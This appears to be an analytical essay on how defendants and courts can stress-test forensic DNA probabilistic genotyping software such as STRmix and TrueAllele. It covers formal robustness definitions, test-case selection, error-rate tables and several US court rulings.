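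*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) is more favourable to adversarial procedure. Its model compares an arbitrator who relies on their own investigations with one who hears two opposing parties. The adversarial procedure is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because of the burden of proof. When neither side produces decisive evidence, the arbitrator can still learn something by holding the silence against the side that should have been able to produce it. With DNA software, that side is normally the prosecution, whose laboratory has the program and the means to make test mixtures.

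Abebe and colleagues suggest a similar inference when they write that a lack of representative data may itself indicate insufficient validation.

People may not reason this way in practice. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) studied experimental disputes in which the decisive facts never came out. The decision-makers did not draw the inferences in Shin's model, and those in the adversarial version of the experiment were more likely than those in the inquisitorial version to divide the disputed amount equally. A criminal jury cannot split its verdict this way, but it might give two conflicting sets of test results equal weight even when one is much weaker.

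*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models an idealised civil case in which both sides pay to produce statistical evidence and show the jury only part of it. The jury starts out biased and mistakes the selected evidence for a random sample, but it still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. That condition fails when only the developer has run studies, which strengthens the case for giving defendants the means to run their own. It would also fail if a defendant presented damaging tests and the prosecution could not afford to respond.

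Selected evidence from one side can sometimes be more useful than a random sample. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared an evaluator who receives a number of random observations with one who receives the same number of observations picked from the top of a larger set. To take the simplest case, let each observation be

x = θ + ε

where θ is the quantity the evaluator wants to know and ε is random noise with cumulative distribution F. If an interested party makes k observations and reports only the highest, the noise in the reported observation has the distribution F<sup>k</sup>.

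Suppose a defendant measures a program's error ten times and reports only the worst result. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the worst of ten results is too high by 1.54 on average. But it also varies less than a single random result, with a standard deviation of about 0.59. A fact-finder who knows there were ten measurements can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise estimate than one random measurement would give. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the worst of ten results varies more than a single one, with a standard deviation of about 1.24, so selection makes the evidence less informative.

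In general, whether selection helps or harms the evaluator depends on the reverse hazard rate, the probability density of the data divided by its cumulative distribution. Selection always helps if this rate is log-supermodular, as it is with normal noise, and always harms the evaluator if it is log-submodular.

The correction works only if the fact-finder knows how many measurements the defendant made. In a 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues found that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the evaluator, although the selected evidence can still be better than a random sample. They also found that selection can help an evaluator who does not notice it, provided that the evaluator begins strongly inclined to reject what the other party is trying to show. This is less reassuring for a fact-finder who starts out undecided, but a judge with great faith in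 DNA software would meet the condition. Unnoticed selection would lead that judge to accept more claims of weakness, and the benefit of accepting more true claims could exceed the harm from accepting more false ones.

Banning selection could also backfire. According to the same draft, a researcher who may choose which results to present can have more reason to collect many of them, and the evaluator can gain from the extra work. Requiring the defence to disclose how many tests it ran would preserve some of that incentive and give the fact-finder the number needed for the correction.

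### A neutral body instead

A well-funded neutral body could in principle do better than any defendant. If it detected 70% of weaknesses and raised no false alarms, a pass would reduce the chance of a weakness to 7% and a failure would prove there was one. At a detection rate of two-thirds, its passes would be as reassuring as those of the harmed party in the example. The practical disagreement is over whether better funding alone could raise its detection rate from 10% to two-thirds.

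Economic theory does not settle whether the harmed party should choose the inputs. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weighed the parties' superior information against a neutral investigator's lack of bias. In their model, the adversarial estimate depends on the difference between each side's most favourable evidence, while the neutral investigator averages a sample. Neither method is better in all circumstances. With DNA software, an average over many kinds of mixture can hide a fault that affects only a few of them, whereas an estimate based on extremes may give too much weight to one freak result.

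Abebe and colleagues think neutral bodies are badly placed to run stress tests. They would instead put technical staff in public defender offices, which are already committed to representing the accused zealously. They hope this would also protect the testers from industry capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. One of the neutral bodies they mention, the National Commission on Forensic Science, no longer exists.

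Their argument against neutral bodies is stronger on motive and knowledge of the case than on technical ability. NIST has scientists and laboratories that few defender offices could match, and a national body could build a large collection of test mixtures for use in many cases. It could also run tests that the harmed party specified. Ortiz's lawyers could describe the mixtures they wanted, and the body would prepare them, run the program and publish every result. The lawyers would supply the motive and the facts of the case, but they couldn't hide the tests the program passed. This seems to offer most of the advantages of both approaches, as long as the body cannot veto a test merely because it would have chosen a different one.

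Testing by both sides also costs more than testing by one, and the extra money can be wasted. The 2018 draft by Di Tillio and colleagues describes a case in which the noise follows a Gumbel distribution and the evaluator knows how much selection has taken place. Selection then doesn't affect the quality of the decision, and the researcher loses the money spent on collecting the extra observations.

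Testing in sequence can limit the expense. Beniers and colleagues showed that when one advocate searches after the other, the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first one found, and so avoid overpaying either. The drawback is that the decision is slower or less informed. Criminal cases already follow a similar sequence, because a defendant has no reason to test STRmix until it has produced an output against them. Many uses of the program would never lead to an adversarial test, and defendants with similar samples could share results.

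Another option is to let both sides help choose the inputs. Some US courts do something similar when thousands of people sue the same company and a judge wants to try a few representative cases first. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, which found that the cases chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers differed significantly from a random selection, while the defendants' choices showed no comparable difference. The finding comes from a single litigation, but it is a reason not to treat a party's chosen sample as representative.

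Cohen and colleagues propose a procedure in which one side divides the available items into groups and the other picks one item from each. Suppose there are nine DNA mixtures, ranked from easiest to hardest for the program, and the court wants to test three. The rules require one group of two and two groups of three, with one mixture left over. If the developer divides the mixtures, it expects the defence to pick the hardest in each group, so it puts the two easiest in the small group, the next three in another group and the next three in the last, and leaves out the hardest. The defence then picks the second, fifth and eighth mixtures in the ranking. The same three would be chosen if the defence divided the mixtures and the developer picked.

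The team proved that this procedure gives the most representative sample possible on three standard measures. But both sides must know the ranking, and a defendant without access to the program would struggle to work it out. A representative sample of all DNA mixtures would also be little use to Ortiz, who needed results on six-person mixtures. The procedure would suit him better if his lawyers first limited the test to six-person mixtures and the two sides then used the procedure to select the individual samples.

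## The formal test

Whichever side picks the individual samples, the court needs a rule that turns the results into a verdict on the program. The rule that Abebe and colleagues propose is short. A tool A passes (F, check)-robust adversarial testing if

check(A, Q) = Pass for every distribution Q in the family F

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **A** is the tool. It takes an input from a set Z, called the data universe, and returns an output from a set O. For STRmix, an input is a crime-scene profile together with a suspect's reference profile, and the output is a likelihood ratio.
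- **Q** is an input distribution, or kind of test case, such as two-person mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA. In practice, a finite set of samples stands in for it.
- **F** is the family of distributions, which contains every kind of case on which the harmed party wants the tool to perform acceptably.
- **check** is the performance check, a rule that converts the tool's results on one distribution into Pass or Fail. It might return Pass only if the rate of false inclusions is below 2%.

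Abebe and colleagues illustrate the definition with a two-person sample containing 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, in which one person probably contributed two to four times as much as the other. The family has three distributions, all of two-person mixtures. One matches the sample's amount of DNA, another the make of laboratory equipment, and the third the two people's proportions. A tool that did well on amount and equipment but badly on proportions would fail.

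If the check compares an error rate with a limit t, the definition amounts to testing the tool on the worst distribution in the family:

max<sub>Q in F</sub> error(A, Q) ≤ t

If the highest error rate in the family F is within the limit, all the others are too. The result therefore depends on the worst distribution in F, and the defence can choose F without knowing in advance which one that is. Good results on one distribution cannot make up for bad results on another, as they could if the results were averaged. Adding a distribution to F can make a passing tool fail, but it cannot help a failing tool pass. Any imperfect tool would fail on a family containing only one of its known mistakes, so Abebe and colleagues also require the family to be relevant to the case, which the two sides may well dispute.

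The parties also have to agree on what A is. The definition treats a tool as a function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but STRmix searches for combinations of profiles partly at random. *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* (Riman, Iyer and Vallone, 2021), the NIST comparison of STRmix with EuroForMix, reports that STRmix gave two true contributors a ratio of 0. Repeating those runs with a longer search gave ratios of about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. In casework, an analyst should review the program's diagnostics and might notice such a result, so the program alone and the program with its analyst can perform differently.

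In Ortiz's case, the defence would want A to include the analyst, because the alleged mistake was the number of contributors the analyst entered. If A were the program alone and testers always entered the true number, as the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories did, no choice of F would reveal that mistake.

### Why the result is pass or fail

The test could instead report the worst error rate in the family. Abebe and colleagues mention this version but prefer a pass-or-fail result, because judges and juries must eventually decide whether a particular tool is valid in a particular case. A pass-or-fail test can also account for confidence intervals and other statistical matters that a jury would otherwise have to interpret.

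Butler and colleagues think it more scientific to treat reliability as a matter of degree, though they recognise that courts must make yes-or-no decisions. A verdict loses information, because with a limit of 2%, a program that errs 2.1% of the time gets the same result as one that errs 40% of the time. Abebe and colleagues accept that the choice of limit is often contentious. But testers can publish the error rates along with the verdict, and probably should, so that the court can see how close the program came to the limit.

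A check is useful mainly because somebody has to write down a standard that the program could fail to meet. The five STRmix validation reports set few such standards. According to Jin and colleagues, all five imply that the program should "reliably resolve" the profiles of true contributors, but none specifies whether a likelihood ratio just above 1 would count. New York's 2016 report concluded that values "remain close" across repeated runs, within a factor of ten, except for the four-person mixture. The exception had no consequence because no limit on this variation had been stated.

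ASB 018 defines validation as showing that a system meets "predetermined specifications", but it does not require laboratories to state any. According to its foreword, validation should give a laboratory's customers confidence in the evidence. Jin and colleagues take "customers" to mean those who pay for the laboratory's services, such as prosecutors. A prosecutor and a defendant may disagree about how many false inclusions are too many, and the formal test uses the defendant's limit.

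### Assembling the test cases

Applying the definition takes three steps. The first is to assemble the data universe, which would ideally be a database of every possible input, with the background circumstances, the tool's output and the correct answer for each. Since no such database exists, Abebe and colleagues suggest pooling data from existing validation studies and public collections.

The largest public collection of DNA profiles is PROVEDIt. Alfonse, Garrett and colleagues produced its 25,164 profiles over four years, under 144 laboratory conditions, each from the DNA of one to five known people (*A large-scale dataset of single and mixed-source short tandem repeat profiles*). The target amounts ranged from 7 to 1,000 picograms, and the mixtures ranged from equal shares to 99 parts of one person's DNA and one part of another's. The team damaged many samples with ultraviolet light,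 enzymes or sound waves, or added humic acid, which interferes with the copying of DNA. Each file name records who contributed and in what proportions, so testers know the correct answer for every profile.

Most of the profiles come from single people, but 5,160 are mixtures. Butler and colleagues count 1,473 mixtures from two people, 1,232 from three, 1,254 from four and 1,201 from five. None comes from six, so the collection could not have supplied the measurement missing from Ortiz's case.

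The mixtures are also less varied than their number suggests. Alfonse and colleagues made all 5,160 from only 37 combinations of people, an average of about 140 profiles per combination. Testers can use them to learn a lot about how damage or small amounts of DNA affect a program, but much less about how results vary from one group of people to another. That variation matters when shared alleles are the suspected cause of error.

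Few alternatives are available. OSAC's *Development of infrastructure to compile and share raw electronic data* (2025), a statement of research needs from a NIST-administered network of forensic-science committees, names PROVEDIt as the main model for a shared database. It says confidentiality keeps many other datasets private and rates the shortage as a major gap with little or no current research.

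Pooling published error rates would be risky even if there were more of them, because laboratories use different software versions and settings. Riman and colleagues expect other teams' results to differ from theirs for this reason. It would be safer to pool the DNA profiles and analyze them with the software version and settings used in the defendant's case.

### Matching the case

The defence then builds the family of distributions. It picks a feature of the evidence, such as the amount of DNA, and collects all the test cases with a similar value. For a sample of 100 picograms, it might take every case with 95 to 105 picograms. Those cases give one distribution. The defence repeats this with other features and with combinations of features.

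Abebe and colleagues describe the resulting family as all the k-way marginals defined by the defendant's features. Here k is the number of features matched at once, and "marginal" means that everything else can vary as it does in the database. Suppose a degraded sample has four contributors and 100 picograms of DNA. Matching one feature at a time gives three distributions: four-person mixtures, 100-picogram samples and degraded samples. Matching two at a time gives another three, such as degraded four-person mixtures. Matching all three gives one more, for a total of seven distributions that describe the defendant's sample in varying detail.

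Combinations matter because a tool may handle two difficulties separately but not together. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) examine a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin. When they grouped patients by both age and race, they found large differences in error that were not apparent from either factor alone. Similarly, a DNA program might do well on four-person mixtures in general and on small samples in general, but badly on small four-person mixtures.

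The number of combinations grows quickly. NIST's review lists more than 20 factors that affect the performance of DNA programs, and 20 factors give 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that although a more specific family is a better guide to the defendant's case, one that is too large or too specific would make validation so burdensome that no statistical software could be used.

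Legal scholars have debated a similar difficulty, the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many groups with different statistics, and it is often unclear which group should count. Abebe and colleagues distinguish the two because the scholars mainly ask how to build a probability model, whereas the formal test examines a finished one. The test also does not require anyone to identify a single correct group, since the tool must pass on every group in the family. The drawback is that each group the defence adds makes the test stricter.

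### Choosing the measure and the limit

The last step is to choose the performance check, which needs a measure and a limit. Abebe and colleagues suggest measuring the rate of false inclusions, which a council of scientific advisers to the US president recommended in 2016 for evaluating several forensic methods. They base the limit on general acceptance, the test that some US courts use to decide whether a scientific method is admissible. Researchers would track what performance their field considers acceptable, and the defence could cite their guidelines. The standard would rise as methods improved, so a program that reads handwritten digits with 80% accuracy, for example, would no longer be acceptable.

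The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the limit set on it. Riman and colleagues compared DNA mixtures from the PROVEDIt dataset with the profiles of people who had not contributed to them, and counted how often each program gave a likelihood ratio above 1.

| Mixtures | Comparisons with non-contributors | STRmix ratios above 1 | EuroForMix ratios above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person | 308 | 1 (0.3%) | 6 (1.9%) |
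| Three-person | 441 | 2 (0.5%) | 41 (9.3%) |
| Four-person | 508 | 14 (2.8%) | 162 (31.9%) |
| All | 1,257 | 17 (1.4%) | 209 (16.6%) |

If any ratio above 1 counts as a false inclusion and the limit is 2%, STRmix passes on the full set of mixtures but fails on the four-person mixtures. EuroForMix fails overall. If only ratios above 1,000 count, both programs pass, because the largest ratio for a non-contributor was 587 from STRmix and 167 from EuroForMix. Both measures are defensible. A ratio of 3 would rarely do a defendant much harm, but a ratio of 587 could if the other evidence was already fairly strong.

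Passing a check that counts only false inclusions is evidence that a program is safe for the defendant, but not that it is good at identifying contributors. A program that excluded everybody would pass. Riman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well EuroForMix and STRmix separated contributors from non-contributors over the whole range of possible cut-offs. EuroForMix tended to give higher ratios to everyone, so it had more false inclusions but only six false exclusions, compared with 26 for STRmix.

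These results would not have settled Ortiz's case under either measure. The team entered the true number of contributors every time and picked the non-contributors at random from a set of US population profiles.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a defendant's sample is a four-person mixture with little DNA. Testers have compared various mixtures with non-contributors 1,000 times, and the defence sets a limit of 2% for false inclusions. The last column of the table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with each result.

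| Test cases | Comparisons | False inclusions | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person | 600 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% to 0.9% |
| Three-person | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Four-person, low DNA | 100 | 6 | 6.0% | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The program passes comfortably when all 1,000 comparisons are counted. But 600 of them involved two-person mixtures, which are easier and do not resemble the defendant's sample. If the defence chooses a family of four-person, low-DNA mixtures, the program fails with an error rate of 6%. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, since even the lower end of the interval is above the limit.

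The three-person mixtures are less clear-cut. Their observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9%. They pass if the check uses the observed rate, and fail if it requires the whole plausible range to be below 2%. The definition permits either rule, so the choice of rule determines which side bears the risk of uncertainty.

The same choice would affect STRmix's real results. If any ratio above 1 counts as a false inclusion, the interval for all 1,257 comparisons runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so the program would fail overall if passing required the whole interval to be below 2%. If failing required the whole interval to be above 2%, STRmix would pass even on the four-person mixtures, where the interval is about 1.5% to 4.6%.

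Now suppose that eight of the 100 comparisons with four-person, low-DNA mixtures involved DNA from relatives, and that none of these produced a false inclusion. The defendant's sample may also contain relatives' DNA, so the defence adds this group to the family of groups to be checked. The observed error rate is zero, but with so few comparisons the true rate could be as high as 37%. Under Abebe and colleagues' rule, the check fails if a group is too small for testers to estimate performance with high confidence, so the program fails on this group despite making no errors. To bring that upper limit below 2%, testers would need at least 183 comparisons with no false inclusions, or 277 with one.

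The rule puts the burden of producing data on those who want to rely on the output, much as Judge Curiel did when he excluded the STRmix evidence against Ortiz.

A defendant could make any program fail by describing the sample in enough detail, since no database contains many cases that match on ten features. Groups can be too small even when they are defined by far fewer features. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of medical prediction models, reports that estimates for patient subgroups were imprecise because the subgroups contained too few people and too few of the events the models were predicting. One remedy would be to report failures from lack of data separately from failures caused by errors, because a lack of data is a reason to run more tests, whereas a high error rate is evidence against the program. Testing many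 groups also makes it more likely that the program will fail on one of them by chance, so a single failure is weaker evidence against it.

The intervals in the example also assume that the comparisons are independent. If the 100 four-person comparisons used only five mixtures, with 20 non-contributors for each, all six false inclusions might come from one unusual mixture. The interval would then understate the uncertainty. The same caution applies to PROVEDIt, which has 37 combinations of people.

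### Related work in machine learning

The formal test borrows from distributionally robust optimisation, a way of training models to withstand changes in the cases they encounter. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error. Robust training looks for the model whose worst error over a family of distributions is lowest:

min<sub>A</sub> max<sub>Q in F</sub> error(A, Q)

The formal test keeps the maximum and drops the minimum, because the model already exists and the test only measures how badly it can do. Developers can still build their tools however they like, which is useful because robust training has a mixed record. In the medical study, none of the approaches consistently did better than ordinary training on all the data, overall or for the worst-off group.

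Li and colleagues also test finished models instead of training new ones, but they report a number, the highest average error in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. In the invented example, if the three kinds of mixture are the only relevant difference between cases, the worst 10% of cases have an error rate of 6% and the worst 20% have an error rate of 3.5%. The error rate falls to the 2% limit when α is about 45%. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness. Here it gives only a weak guarantee that every subpopulation making up at least about 45% of the data stays within the limit.

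With this method, nobody has to guess where the weakness lies. But it can disadvantage a defendant because it covers only subpopulations that are large enough. Six-person mixtures made up 2.3% of the largest pooled study of STRmix, so a guarantee for every subpopulation of 5% or more would not have covered Ortiz. In the formal test, the defence can choose a group because it resembles the case, however rare that group is.

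Multicalibration is an even closer relative. It applies most directly to programs that predict probabilities, such as the risk scores used at bail hearings. A score is calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% go on to do what the score predicts. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a lender could assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would harm the members who were likely to repay. A multicalibrated predictor has to be calibrated, within a small margin, on every group in a large and overlapping collection, which might be all the groups that four attributes can define.

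Abebe and colleagues note that their definition generalises multicalibration, which is the case where F contains one distribution for each group and the check returns Pass if the predictor is calibrated on that group. The definition also covers multi-accuracy, a weaker condition that requires only that the average prediction be about right in each group.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues leave out small groups because no algorithm can learn to be accurate about every tiny group from limited data. Under Abebe and colleagues' rule, however, the tool fails if a group is too small. The approaches differ because multicalibration gives developers a target they can reach, while the formal test is meant to show whether a fact-finder has good reason to rely on an output.

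Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a group that did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked the group's potential, or the group may have been lucky. They therefore require the algorithm to be accurate only for groups that it could have identified efficiently from the data. If a defendant searches the test results for a group with bad results, those results may also be due to chance, which is a good reason to fix the family before running the tests.

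Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, approach the problem through attempts to expose a predictor. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives patient files that contain either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The program succeeds if the board cannot tell which it has received. Formally, for every test D in a chosen class,

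|Pr[D(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[D(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε

where i is a patient, o* is the real outcome, õ is the simulated outcome and ε is a small margin.

The difficulty of meeting this condition depends on what the board can see. If it sees only the files, the condition is essentially multi-accuracy. If it also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the files, the condition is essentially multicalibration. The board might also be able to run the program on any patient it chooses, or read the code. Dwork and colleagues proved that, under plausible assumptions, a predictor has to be much more complex to withstand these last two kinds of scrutiny. They regard this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query the risk tools that courts use, instead of giving them only past predictions. A defendant who wants to test new inputs also needs to be able to query the tool.

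The formal test adds little to this work mathematically, since all these definitions require a condition to hold for every member of a collection. The main difference is who chooses the collection and the condition. A developer could decide which groups to protect and then publish a multicalibrated risk score, and the guarantee would not help a defendant from any other group. Under Abebe and colleagues' definition, the defence chooses both the collection and the condition in each case. The definition also applies to outputs other than outcome probabilities, such as likelihood ratios.

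### Tasks with no scientific basis

The test assumes that the tool performs a meaningful task. Abebe and colleagues describe a program that rates a person's "latent criminality" from a photograph of their face. No scientific community accepts any measure of success at this task, and Abebe and colleagues consider that reason enough to contest the output. They also warn that difficulty in choosing a measure is an imperfect sign that a task is flawed.

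A vendor could easily supply a measure by defining latent criminality as having a criminal record, collecting photographs of people with and without one, and counting the program's mistakes. If the program recognised the kinds of people the police tend to arrest, it might do well on every distribution the defence chose. Passing these tests would show only that the program could predict who had a record.

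Less extreme tools can have a similar flaw. Some scholars argue that the risk scores used at bail hearings treat missing a court appointment, fleeing the area and violently harming someone as the same risk. A score could predict this combined outcome accurately for every group in the family, and a judge still couldn't tell from it whether the defendant was dangerous or merely forgetful. For some other systems, nobody ever learns the right answer, so the check has nothing to compare their outputs with. Abebe and colleagues therefore advise defence lawyers to make a flaw in the task their main argument against a system, which requires them to recognise the flaw without help from the test.

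## Which inputs the harmed party may choose

A defendant who may choose any test inputs could discredit almost any program. For example, a defence lawyer could resubmit only the 17 comparisons in which STRmix wrongly favoured inclusion in the NIST study, and report an error rate close to 100% instead of 1.4%.

Suppose the defendant's lawyer tested STRmix on samples chosen because the program fails on them. The failures would be genuine, but STRmix would fail this test whether or not it had trouble with samples like the defendant's, so a fact-finder could learn nothing about the defendant's sample from the result. Choosing samples because they resemble the evidence avoids this problem, since the program then has a real chance of passing.

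A test input is relevant if it shares a feature with the evidence and there is good reason to think the feature affects how often the program errs. Abebe and colleagues imagine a tool that looks for a particular person in video footage of a crime committed on a Tuesday night. Footage from other nights would be relevant because such software may err more often in the dark, but footage from other Tuesdays would not be, even if the tool's known mistakes happened to fall on Tuesdays.

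For DNA mixtures, lawyers can take the features to test from lists that scientists drew up before the case began. According to the Ortiz order on FindLaw, the US president's scientific advisers told judges to check whether published studies covered samples similar to the one in the case in quantity, quality, number of contributors and the share of DNA from the person of interest. A defendant who uses this list is harder to accuse of choosing inputs because the program fails on them.

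### What the rules of evidence require

Two of the Federal Rules of Evidence limit which inputs the harmed party may choose. Rule 402 bars irrelevant evidence. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the outcome. In Ortiz's case, the fact would be whether STRmix's figure of 542 million was credible, and results on six-person mixtures would bear on it directly. Abebe and colleagues expect prosecutors to use these rules to keep out tests on irrelevant inputs.

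The phrase "any tendency" is easy to satisfy, however. Results on ten-person mixtures might reveal a little about how a program handles six-person mixtures, so Rule 401 would exclude absurd choices but few slanted ones. Rule 403 lets judges exclude even relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. That would be a sound reason to reject the test on 17 known failures.

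Neither rule settles whether the right comparison is all five-person mixtures, only those with little DNA, or only those that include relatives. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not resolve disputes in which the prosecution contests the defence's choices. They argue that trying to apply it would at least show where scrutiny of the software ran into difficulty. That has some value, because a court can do more with a specific disagreement about six-person mixtures than with a general complaint that STRmix is unreliable, but the judge still has to decide which comparison is right.

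### One sample, several error rates

The disagreement is hard to settle because every sample belongs to many groups, which can have different error rates. Suppose the sample is a three-person mixture in which two people each left about 8% of the DNA, and the suspect is supposedly one of them. A program might make false inclusions in 1% of comparisons with three-person mixtures, 3% of those with mixtures that have a contributor below 10%, and 6% of those with three-person mixtures in which two people each left about 8%. All three rates are correct, and the sample belongs to all three groups. A narrower group is more like the sample but has fewer members from which to estimate an error rate, and the narrowest contains only the sample itself, for which nobody knows the right answer.

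This is the reference class problem. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued in 2007 that the difficulty of choosing a group limits the value of statistical models in court. In 2009 Edward Cheng suggested a remedy from model selection, the branch of statistics for choosing which variables a model should include. Its methods typically score a model on how well it fits the data and subtract a penalty for complexity, so a variable is included only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

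The problem is less serious for someone testing a finished program. A model's builder must choose one set of variables because the model has to give a single figure for each case. But someone testing STRmix can report the error rate for every group, since rates of 1%, 3% and 6% for different groups do not contradict one another.

The problem recurs when a juror asks how likely this particular output is to be wrong, because each of the three rates suggests a different answer. With the formal test, no one has to choose among those answers, but people must instead argue about which groups belong in the family.

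Cheng's remedy could help with that argument too. Testers could check whether the contributors' proportions help to predict the program's errors after accounting for the number of people and the amount of DNA. If they don't, the court would have little reason to treat mixtures with unusual proportions as a separate group. For a rare combination, though, there may be too little data to detect a real effect.

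### Four disputed DNA samples

Courts in these cases have not had to rule on a full adversarial performance evaluation, but they have had to decide whether existing studies were similar enough to the evidence. The arguments over that similarity show what a defendant might reasonably ask to test.

| Case | DNA evidence | Alleged gap in testing | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Lewis, 2020 | Four people, smallest share 6% | Too many people, too small a share | Link to Lewis admitted |
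| United States v. Ortiz, 2024 | Five or six people | Six-person mixtures | Excluded |
| United States v. Johnston, 2025 | Three or four people from a household of six | Relatives | Excluded |
| Maryland v. Williams, 2025 | Three people in proportions 10:1:1 | Those proportions | Admitted |

In Ortiz's case the two sides disagreed about how many people had contributed to the sample. The defence would want to test with six-person mixtures, and the prosecution could object that its analyst had counted five people. The order on FindLaw cites a simulation study in which 86% of six-person mixtures looked like mixtures of five or fewer people because contributors shared alleles. Judge Curiel concluded from this and similar studies that the analyst had probably undercounted.

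The studies support that conclusion less directly than the judge suggested. They show how often six-person mixtures appear to have fewer contributors, but the court needed the chance that a mixture counted as five-person really had six. In the study of 31 laboratories, analysts correctly counted 36% of five-person mixtures and undercounted every six-person one. If they counted all the six-person mixtures as five-person, and both were equally common in casework, about 74% of apparent five-person mixtures would have six contributors. If five-person mixtures were five times as common, that share would fall to 36%. The twelve peaks and the mother and daughter in the car would raise the chance for Ortiz's sample. Even a 36% chance is high enough to make six-person mixtures relevant, and the prosecution could ask for five-person mixtures as well.

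The amount of DNA was also less certain than it looked. The laboratory recovered 450 picograms from the gun, less than the recommended 500. Each run through the measuring instrument used about 15% of the sample, and the analyst relied on the third run to count contributors, when roughly 325 picograms remained. Testing only mixtures within a few picograms of 450 would be falsely precise. A range from 300 to 450 would cover both amounts.

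Curiel also gave weight to the fact that most laboratories could not run STRmix on six-person samples. That limit applies when an analyst enters six contributors, so it would not prevent them from testing six-person mixtures with the number of contributors entered as five.

The number of contributors entered can greatly affect the result. *United States v. Williams* (Orrick, 2019), a California murder case, involved a program called Bullet, which the laboratory had validated for four-person mixtures but not for five. When the laboratory entered five contributors instead of four, the likelihood ratio fell substantially. The court found too little evidence that the mixture had only four. In *United States v. Jazzmon Russell*, a federal appeals court later cited this case and Ortiz's as examples of how a lack of proper validation may make DNA evidence unreliable.

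*United States v. Lewis* (2020) raises the question of whose share of the DNA matters. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, police recovered a gun, and STRmix gave a ratio of more than a billion for Kenneth Lewis on each of three swabs. Lewis argued that studies had not shown the program to be reliable for mixtures of more than three people in which the smallest share was below 20%. The mixtures in his case had four contributors, and the smallest share was 6%.

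But Lewis's own estimated share was 56%, and the swabs held plenty of good-quality DNA, so the most relevant test would examine how often STRmix links a non-contributor to the largest share of a four-person mixture. Tests on 6% contributors would be more relevant to the finding that the police officers and the landlord had not left DNA on the gun, because a program can more easily miss someone who left very little. The court admitted the link to Lewis but not these exclusions, which fell below STRmix's established threshold for reliability. The relevant test inputs for a single mixture can therefore depend on which output the prosecution wants to use.

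Prosecutors in Ortiz's case pointed out that the laboratory in Lewis had miscounted contributors 55% to 65% of the time, and the court still admitted its evidence. Curiel replied that little besides these general error rates had suggested a miscount in Lewis's sample. That is a fair reason to treat the two cases differently when a judge decides whether to exclude evidence. But a defendant who only wants to include miscounted mixtures in a test should have to show less, because the program may pass it.

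The dispute in Maryland v. Williams was about the proportions of a DNA mixture. TrueAllele linked Darius Williams to DNA from under the fingernails of a person stabbed to death in Baltimore in 2020, with a likelihood ratio of 419 million. Williams's supposed share of the DNA was 8%, or 240 picograms. According to Perlin (2025) in *How Courts Understand DNA Evidence*, the defence objected that the laboratory had not tested a three-person mixture in the proportions 10:1:1. The defence relied on the idea of a "factor space", in which testers consider combinations of factors, from the NIST review by Butler and colleagues.

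Perlin, whose company makes TrueAllele, testified that testing every combination was impossible because ten factors with ten levels each would require ten billion experiments. Perlin also thinks such testing is unnecessary, because the result in court falls between results on easier and harder samples. Cybergenetics' *Fall Newsletter* (2025) adds that the ratio for Williams was typical of more than 100 results from the laboratory's own validation study. The judge admitted the evidence.

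Bracketing works well when difficulty increases in one direction. If TrueAllele does well with contributors at 20% and at 1%, it will probably do well at 8%. But a 10:1:1 mixture also has two people who left equal amounts, so peak heights do little to help a program tell their alleles apart. A mixture with shares of 90%, 9% and 1% has a smaller contributor but lacks that difficulty, so it isn't harder in every respect. A typical likelihood ratio also doesn't show how often non-contributors to 10:1:1 mixtures receive ratios of that size. Williams's lawyers could have asked for tests on a few dozen 10:1:1 mixtures.

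In the Johnston case, a tester could easily choose DNA mixtures that match the wrong feature of the case. Prosecutors accused Tyler Johnston of sexually abusing a child, identified as Jane Doe, and relied on DNA from stains on the family's comforter. Six people in the household used the comforter, but Hausman, Pollock and colleagues (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society*, which supports Johnston, report that the laboratory classed five stains as three-person mixtures and one as a four-person mixture. Test mixtures from six people would therefore match the number of people who used the comforter, but would have more contributors than the laboratory assigned to any of these stains.

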